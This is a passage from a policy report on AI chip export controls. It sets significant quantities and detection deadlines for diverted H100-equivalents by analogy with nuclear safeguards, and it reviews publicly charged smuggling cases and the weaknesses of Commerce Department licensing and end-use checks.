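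Diverted chips have to be shipped and installed before they can be used for training. The counterpart of the IAEA's ready-made bomb factory is a finished building with power, cooling and network links. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, so 1,000 would need 1.6 megawatts and 10,000 would need 16. If the building is ready, a month seems a fair guess for shipping and installation. A buyer without such a building would need far longer. If the chips stay where they are and only the user changes, shipping and installation take no time.

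Under these assumptions, the conversion time for a run of 10²⁶ operations is six to nine weeks with 100,000 H100s and five to twelve months with 10,000. With 1,000, it is at least three years, and few developers would start a run that long.

### Why a year is about the longest useful run

A developer who wants the best possible model by a given date can start training now or wait for better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. If these together make the effective computing power available to a new run grow exponentially at a rate *g*, a run of length *T* that ends on that date achieves a total amount of computation proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*). This total is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*, so a run longer than that would achieve less than one that started later.

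Parshall uses this formula, which comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, to set a detection window of two years. That is the closest published equivalent of a timeliness goal for AI computing, but it assumes a treaty has already slowed progress. At today's annual rates of improvement (1.37x for chips, 3x for algorithms and 3.5x for spending), Parshall calculates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months.

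Someone with a fixed stock of diverted chips benefits over time only from better algorithms, not from better hardware or bigger budgets on the open market, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 and the limit is about 11 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It finds that frontier runs have been lengthening by about 1.4 times a year and judges runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A sensible test for a quantity of chips is therefore what it could train in one year.

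### Candidate quantities

US regulators have already set one threshold in their November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese customers, which applies only above 12,000,000 TPP of advanced chips. That equals 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 758 would have cost about $24 million. They would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and could train a model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B in seven months.

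Proposals for AI treaties set very different limits on computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits: the draft treaty, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table converts these limits, and the sizes of some actual training runs, into the number of H100s that could finish a run of that size in one year at 35% utilisation.

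| Line | Operations | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10²² | 1 |
| Draft treaty: ban on training | 10²⁴ | 92 |
| US remote-access limit | 8 × 10²⁴ | 758 |
| *Pause Button*: ban; *Narrow Path* and Aguirre: licensing begins | 10²⁵ | 920 |
| Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 9,200 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 46,000 |
| *Narrow Path* and Aguirre: ban | 10²⁷ | 92,000 |

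The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The draft treaty sets its threshold low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable. It is meant to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, with inspectors in every country, so its limits are far stricter than an export agency would need.

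Three of the proposals also limit the combined speed of a group of chips, which is closer to what an export official can count. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, partly because few individuals own that many. Based on the H100's 16-bit speed, *A Narrow Path* begins licensing at about 100 H100s and bans clusters of more than about 10,000, while Aguirre's thresholds are ten times higher. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would reach the training limit in about 11 months. Under *A Narrow Path* it would take nine years, so the speed limit is the main constraint.

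### A working value

About 1,000 H100-equivalents is a defensible significant quantity for exports at the end of 2026. A cautious value should be below the size of a typical frontier run. One thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 11 months. That number of operations is a tenth of the upper bound Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models, and the company says many of them used considerably less than the bound. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers' models, having earlier accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point. The American limit of 758 H100s is close to the 1,000 proposed here.

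Developers need chips for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, so one objection is that 1,000 chips is too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 2.4 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents if 12 million were in operation. By comparison, 1,000 chips are negligible. But a developer that copies published methods can skip many of the experiments, and one that starts from an open model can skip most of the training.

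The objection has more force for someone who fears a rival at the frontier than for someone who fears a particular capability, and this is the main weakness of any single number. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year, according to the estimate that the draft treaty uses. If both trends held, a frontier model and a fixed capability that took the same computing power to train today would differ by a factor of 15 in a year. Growth at the frontier may be slowing, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger runs. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations for its initial training.

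### Better algorithms shorten the deadline

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a significant quantity of 1,000 H100s at the end of 2026 becomes about 330 a year later and 110 a year after that. An agency could instead keep the quantity at 1,000 and shorten the deadline, since a run that took 11 months at first would take less than four months after a year and about five weeks after two. Either way, it would need to revise its figure for chips every year, which it doesn't need to do for plutonium because the physics stays the same.

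Even yearly revision might be too slow. The draft treaty cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such gains are continuing. Co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, but still regards computing power as an important foundation.

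In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous poster backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient (both figures are guesses), matching it would still take about 10²⁶ operations. That would take years on 1,000 H100s.

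Small clusters may also gain less than average from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. The threefold yearly gain is therefore a cautious assumption about someone with a few hundred diverted chips, and an inspector who used it would err on the side of looking too early.

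### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

A training run stopped halfway still leaves a usable model, whereas half the plutonium needed for a bomb is not enough to build one. Suppose someone diverts 10,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ operations and inspectors notice 30 days after training starts. That detection would be timely under the nuclear standard, because the run would still have ten months to go. But by then the chips would have performed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as it took to train gpt-oss-120B. Late detection is still more useful for chips than for plutonium. It cannot prevent a bomb that has already been built, but taking away the chips, or the spare parts and software that keep them running, denies the holder further computing for as long as the loss lasts.

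The chips could also arrive separately and run in different buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall simulated such a network and found that about 130 sites with 16 H100s each could complete 10²⁶ operations in two years, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. That is about 2,100 chips, only about 6% more than a single data centre would need.

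Memory limits this approach because every site has to hold the whole model. With the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s normally have, the developer must train a smaller model for longer, which raises the number of sites needed from about 130 to almost 300. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the memory limit raises the number from about 1,300 to almost 34,000. Splitting up a diverted stock is therefore easy at today's typical frontier scale but close to impossible at ten times that scale.

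A limit on each shipment or each buyer is therefore not enough for export controls. Ninety-five buyers who each divert one server with eight H100s have together diverted 760 chips, just over the American limit. The November rule adds up the chips in linked data centres for the same reason. A significant quantity of chips has to be counted as a running total across everyone who might be supplying the same user. Nuclear inspectors face this problem too, which they call protracted diversion, but within a single state's accounts.

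The nuclear standard fits worst when diverted chips are used to run finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A model with a trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and fits in two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. Whoever has the servers can download an open model and start using it the day the servers are running.

That can be enough to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The amount of hardware needed will probably keep falling, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

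Further training of an existing model falls between the two cases. The draft treaty bans it above 10²³ operations for models that predate the agreement. A stock of 758 H100s would reach that limit in four and a half days.

### Deadlines for three different concerns

Because of these differences, the deadline depends on what the exporting government wants to prevent.

| Concern | Diverted H100s | Time from diversion to result | Longest useful interval between checks |
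|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 6–9 weeks | one month |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | 5–12 months | three months |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 | 5–12 months | three months |
| Running an existing model, including for military use | 16 or more | days after installation | none; the check has to come before delivery |
| Growth of a national stock | running total, tens of thousands | gradual | three months, to limit the loss to a quarter |

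Checks must be frequent enough to catch a training run while authorities can still act. If 1,000 chips were used for a run of 10²⁵ operations, a check every three months would leave authorities two to nine months to act, depending on the assumed training speed. A yearly check would come too late on the faster assumptions and barely in time on the slower ones. Three months is also the IAEA's goal for plutonium in used fuel, and under the draft treaty, states would be asked to update their chip registers every 90 days. A three-month interval will remain adequate only if the amount of diverted computing power treated as significant is lowered each year as algorithms improve.

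No schedule of inspection visits would detect diverted chips before they could be used to run models. Sixteen chips can be at work within days of installation, and the simplest harmful uses need too few chips for any inspectorate to track. An army that wants thousands of copies of a model analysing images or planning operations at once needs many more, but each added chip is useful from its first day. The useful measures are therefore those that keep the chips from arriving or limit how long the holder can use them.

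A government may instead worry about a rival's total computing power, including what the rival uses for experiments and commercial services. The deadline for detecting diversion then depends on how quickly the chips lose value as they age. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so a fixed stock of chips loses about 70% of its share of the world's computing power in a year. If a diverted chip's value to the rival is proportional to that share, the rival has used up a fraction 1 − 3.3^(−*t*) of the chip's lifetime value after *t* years. That is about 10% after one month, 25% after three months, 45% after six months and 70% after a year.

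A diversion has to be much larger to matter for this concern. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that China has about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, which would be roughly 1.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. Diverting 1,000 chips would add less than 0.1% to that amount, while diverting 100,000 would add almost 7%. On these grounds, an agency would have reason to raise an alarm over a hundred diversions of 1,000 chips, but not over one. Even if it learned of all hundred only after a year, it would still have reason to act, because the chips would retain about 30% of their competitive value.

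## How AI chips have been diverted, and how long detection took

To stop a training run on 1,000 or 10,000 diverted chips, officials would need to check at least every three months. In the smuggling cases that US prosecutors have made public, between one and almost four years passed from the first alleged offence to the charge. These intervals overstate how long detection took, because investigators work in secret for months before anyone is charged. The public cases also exclude schemes that nobody has found.

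### The known routes

To plan inspections at a nuclear plant, IAEA analysts carry out a diversion path analysis. They list the ways an operator could remove material and hide each removal, then choose checks to match. The same analysis can be done for chips, with court papers as the main evidence.

The simplest way to divert chips is resale, in which a company in a country where the sale is allowed buys chips and sells them on to someone in China. The first delivery is genuine, and its records may be accurate. A visit before the resale would find a real business, so only a later visit, or a running count of what the company should still hold, would reveal that the chips were gone.

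In other cases, the stated end user is false from the start. It is either a shell company or a real firm lending its name to a customer who has already arranged to receive the chips. Careful vetting before the sale can catch this. Smugglers often combine false end users with resale, sending goods through one or more third countries under a cover name.

Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, which may involve no deception. The chips can stay with their declared owner in their declared data centre in Southeast Asia, and an inspector who counted them would find none missing. Such a purchase is a diversion only if the export rules restrict sales to companies with a Chinese parent.

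C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

For about a year it was unclear whether American firms needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had required one, but the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that such sales do need a licence, but allowed firms that had bought controlled items without one to keep running them until further notice.

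*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that wants stricter controls, treats the guidance as an admission that American firms may have sold an untold number of chips this way. The brief calls the sales illicit but also blames Commerce for never clarifying whether the licence requirement still applied. If the requirement had lapsed, the sales were lawful and did not count as diversion. If it was still in force, officials could probably have found many violations in the sellers' order books, without inspections abroad.

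The evidence for the scale of diversion is indirect. FDD notes that orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, surged during a boom in data centre construction, but ordinary customers would have produced a surge too. FDD also criticises the guidance for not requiring chip makers to investigate their buyers. The November 2026 licence requirement closed part of the gap, because it also applies to Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries it covers because of diversion risk.

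### The Super Micro case

The largest known case is *United States v. Liaw*, which federal prosecutors in New York made public on 19 March 2026. It concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name for customers in China.

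The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that many of the servers went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and finally to China. False records allegedly named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. The indictment calls it only "Company-1". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm that had been a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy, and named Alibaba among the eventual customers, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026). If they are right, the company would probably have looked respectable in a pre-licence check.

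The Southeast Asian company's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. Press accounts often give that total as the value of the diverted servers, but the Justice Department gives a figure for only one period of diversion, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, or 16 times the significant quantity proposed here for exports. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000. Both estimates are rough and probably low, because some of the servers held newer B200 chips, which provide more computing power per dollar.

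Prosecutors allege that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the purchases grew, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data centre space for its servers.

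Prosecutors also allege that the defendants displayed non-working replicas for a company audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December, after the real servers had gone to China. The IAEA also plans for dummy items, by measuring a sample of containers. A larger sample would have helped little in this case. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who picks five at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one dummy, but will miss it without a test that tells a replica from a working server.

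Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account of the scheme but doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

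If the allegations are right, inspectors probably came too late to detect the diversion before the chips could have been used to complete a large training run. They inspected in December, about seven months after the diversions of spring 2025. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in three and a half to eight months, including a month for shipping and installation.

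### Four other cases

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, published in December 2025, describes Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Intermediaries allegedly told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence, and the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. They also charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the announcement was published.

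A post-shipment verification would have done little to stop this scheme, because the declared buyer was often in the United States and the paperwork disguised the export. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but these chips left directly from the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He asked how many more such schemes there were.

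In the Thai case, a seller stopped the sale. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three people began conspiring in about May 2023 and that October ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. One of the three certified that the servers were not bound for China and paid more than $20 million towards them in January 2024. During a compliance review that month, the server company noticed that one of the other people on the emails ran a firm based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user.

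The sale fell through. In April 2024 one of the three tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that sale failed too. Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026, more than two years after the first supplier had raised questions. The charges have not been proven.

Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company called Earthmade Computer, has been indicted but not convicted. The Department of Justice announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), two days after a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others bought controlled servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents about the end users. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade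 received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

The Lui indictment suggests that a government official was told about one diversion early on. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, which were shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That March an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China, according to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). It is unclear whether Washington learned of this at the time, and the arrest came two and a half years later.

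On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chip. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, the 74 contained 592. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so these chips would exceed a significant quantity of 1,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say company staff must make on-site checks of anyone buying more than eight such servers. That safeguard is weak if insiders are involved, and prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips.

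Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all appear in these cases, and all four now fall under the November 2026 licence requirement, so BIS will have records of many sales it did not have to approve before. But the requirement would not cover sales to a false buyer inside the United States, and smugglers could move to other countries.

### The detection-lag table

| Case | Alleged start | First known suspicion | Public charge | Interval from start to charge | Quantity | What led to discovery |
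|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about October 2023 | company audit by August 2025; Commerce inspection in December 2025 | March 2026 | 29 months | $2.5 billion sold to the intermediary; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | not public |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | by October 2025, when Hsu pleaded guilty | December 2025 | 14 months | at least $160 million, including attempts | not public |
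| Thai orders | about May 2023; first order in October 2023 | January 2024, by the server company | March 2026 | 34 months | 600 controlled servers in the first order; none delivered | supplier reviews stopped the sale; what alerted officials is not public |
| Lui | 2023 | March 2024, email to a Malaysian official | October 2026 | 33–45 months | more than $300 million | not public |
| Taiwan | not public | not public | August 2026 | unknown | 74 servers delivered, 56 stopped | not public; Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrest of two former employees |

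For timely detection, the interval ends when someone with the power to act notices the loss, which can be long before anyone is charged. Officials took no more than a year to notice the Gatekeeper diversion, since Hsu had pleaded guilty by then. In the Super Micro case, the upper limit is 26 months, from the alleged start to the December inspection, though officials may have been suspicious much earlier. Still, a year is four times the three-month interval, and $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in roughly two months.

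The earliest known warnings came from people outside BIS. Suppliers questioned the Thai order within three months, and an email about Lui's servers reached a Malaysian official about two months after the order. Super Micro's compliance staff also had the purchase records and could compare them with the buyer's data centre space. Prosecutors rarely reveal tips or intelligence, so an end-use check may have contributed to a case without being disclosed. Still, the sellers had much of the useful information early, and faster reporting from them to BIS might shorten the delay more than extra inspections would.

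### Why charged cases cannot show the average delay

The table omits undiscovered schemes, whose delays are still growing. If schemes had begun at a steady rate over the four years since the United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022, and investigators had uncovered a fifth of the remaining hidden ones each year, the average scheme would last about four and a half years before discovery. But only a third would have been discovered so far, after an average of 14 months. Judging by those cases alone would make detection look nearly four times as fast as it was.

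Other biases are harder to quantify. Prosecutors choose cases they can prove, and may prefer large ones. The alleged starting date is the earliest they can document, so the diversion may have begun earlier and taken longer to detect. But the time they take to build a case makes detection look slower than it was.

Some suspicions of diversion may never lead to a charge. Megaspeed, a Singapore company formerly part of a Chinese gaming business, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean officials have examined whether chips passed through it to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* cites a Bloomberg report on gaps between the data centre capacity Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times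 report that Commerce investigators had spent months on a Singaporean company they suspected of smuggling when their work suddenly stopped.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published in December 2026, quotes a source who said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that department investigators turned to the FBI. No court has tested these insiders' accounts. If they are accurate, some diversions are missing from the table because their cases stalled after officials had detected them.

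### How many chips in total

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had only scattered public evidence.

The later charges make the bottom of that range look too low. Earthmade allegedly received $176 million from January to October 2024, enough to buy about 5,600 H100s. If the allegations are true, the two cases alone would reach 10,000 chips as long as at least about $140 million of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro sales was for servers diverted in 2024.

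A 2026 estimate by Culper Research, a short-seller, is much higher. The firm alleges that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year still depended on China, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. A June 2026 document from the Senate Banking Committee repeats the claim. Nvidia's computing revenue that financial year was well over $100 billion, so the alleged share would be more than $20 billion, or at least 640,000 H100s at the 2025 price.

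Culper's figure deserves caution because Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's share price falls. The figure also combines smuggling with sales through intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful. From a single year's sales, it equals more than 40% of the roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents estimated for all of China's AI computing power, which includes lawful imports and Chinese-made chips. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless many of the chips stayed in data centres outside China, as chips at foreign subsidiaries would. Those chips should be counted separately from chips smuggled into China.

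### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's public position has changed. The Senate Banking Committee document quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, Newsweek reported.

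Those two statements are compatible, because a seller can follow the rules and still supply a smuggler who lies convincingly. It is harder to tell how thoroughly Nvidia investigates its buyers. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), published on 2 October 2026, the day after Lui's arrest, reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. The Thai case shows that a chip maker's checks can work, since the first sale collapsed after the company could not verify the end user.

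Nvidia has since tightened its screening in Asia. It sent inspectors to customers' sites, telephoned customers to check that their businesses were real, and cut its list of authorised customers by more than half, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. A cut that large suggests the earlier screening was loose, although some companies may have left the list for reasons unrelated to smuggling. The new list should make it harder for shell companies to buy chips, but it offers less protection against a genuine company that passes inspection and resells the chips a month later.

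## Export licences and end-use checks

BIS has most of the responsibility for catching genuine buyers who later resell their chips, through licence conditions and visits. Suppose an American company wants to send 125 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H200s, to a cloud provider in Shanghai. These 1,000 chips equal one significant quantity at the value proposed here for exports.

### From the order to the licence

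The exporter first classifies the chips under entry 3A090. It then checks every party to the sale against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. For controlled goods worth more than $50,000, a Chinese buyer must generally obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The Chinese government therefore learns of the sale before BIS rules on it.

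The exporter then applies to BIS online. Licensing officers review the application with other departments, mainly Defense, State and Energy. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go up through a series of interagency committees. By law the government has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

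The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The 2023 average was 38 days, according to Warren's letter. Bloomberg's reporting, carried in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, offers one explanation. People familiar with the bureau said its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. Another person familiar with its operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

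Exporters lose sales because of the wait, but two months is enough time to send someone to the buyer's address before any chip leaves the country. BIS rarely does so. In fiscal 2025 it made 54 pre-licence checks across all goods and countries, or about one for every 565 applications it processed in the calendar year. If a buyer wants only to run finished AI models, a visit after export would be too late.

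Visits after delivery partly make up for this, because BIS uses the results when it reviews the same company's next application. That helps with regular customers but not with a shell company that places one large order and disappears.

### What the H200 licence requires

BIS reviews the Shanghai sale case by case under a rule it adopted in January 2026. According to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the same cloud provider ordered the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore, BIS would presume denial.

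Besides the limits on speed, volume and remote users, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe the physical security of the buyer's site. A cloud provider must agree not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it.

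The independent laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, test them there and have no stake in the sale. It may pick its own sample from each batch. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), routing chips through the United States also has a fiscal purpose. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the country for testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

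The laboratory test is the only independent inspection the rule requires. It confirms, before the chips are shipped to the buyer, that they are no faster than the exporter declared. The rule sets no schedule of visits to the buyer.

In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler defended the policy, saying that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran doubt that the conditions will control much once the chips are in China, partly because China's policy of merging civilian and military research blurs the line the licence is supposed to enforce.

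Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the 50% cap would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is almost 1,000 significant quantities, with about two-thirds as much computing power as China was estimated to have at the start of 2026. Actual sales could be far lower, since Beijing has reportedly approved imports selectively and sometimes required firms to buy Chinese chips as well. But if even 1% of a million chips went to a prohibited user, that user would have enough chips to train a model near today's frontier within a year.

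### Choosing which shipments to check

When the servers leave the United States, the exporter files a record in the Automated Export System, a government database of shipments. For controlled goods going to China, the exporter must file whatever their value and include their export-control classification. Export compliance specialists at BIS search these records, along with licences and intelligence reports, for shipments worth checking in person.

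The Office of Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, examined how they choose as part of its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May. Its auditors reviewed checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and interviewed the eight specialists who had selected them. The goods and destinations differ from those in the chip trade with China, but the specialists' methods are not specific to Russia.

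Most of the specialists did not know about BIS's annual guide to targeting priorities or did not use it. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. A check on a five-year-old delivery may still expose a dishonest company, but for AI chips it would come long after any training run had finished. None of the specialists carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. The auditors had reported similar problems in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

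Old software makes the search harder. Specialists filter millions of shipping records by hand and copy the results into spreadsheets, work that a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traced the bureau's core systems to 2006. It also cited a 2022 estimate by BIS employees that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

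### The visit and the rating

Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist notifies the company, the foreign government or both, and an export control officer arranges the trip. These officers work from American embassies and consulates and carried out 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. For countries outside their areas, BIS sends Sentinel teams, which are pairs of agents from the United States who make 25 to 30 checks in a week. The Senate staff reported that a team might visit each of these countries only once every two or three years.

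In Shanghai, the officer would check whether the cloud provider is a real business, whether the 125 servers arrived, and whether they are still there and doing what the licence allows. The officer may photograph the equipment and collect invoices or shipping papers. A visit can establish whether the servers are there if the officer can tell a working server from a replica, which allegedly did not happen at the Commerce inspection in the Super Micro case. A visit is much less suited to checking how the servers are used, because a server looks the same whoever is logged in to it.

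The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in Washington makes the final decision:

- Favourable: the company is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow.
- Unfavourable: the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user or place.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company could not be found or would not cooperate.

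Supervisors often decide with little evidence. The auditors reviewed 157 of the checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that specialists had left shipping papers or other evidence out of the bureau's case system for 111 of them. The specialists later produced more documents for 79, but for seven they could not find any, not even the officer's report of the visit.

### What happens after a bad rating

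After an unfavourable rating, the specialist has to open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, so that its future licence applications get a closer look. An unverified company also goes on the watch list. BIS may then add it to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Being listed makes exporters more careful about selling to them.

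Specialists often skipped or delayed these steps. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks that the auditors examined had led to no investigative lead. They also looked at 94 unverified checks to see when the company reached the watch list:

| Time from closing the check to the watch list | Checks |
|---|---|
| Promptly | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| More than a year | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

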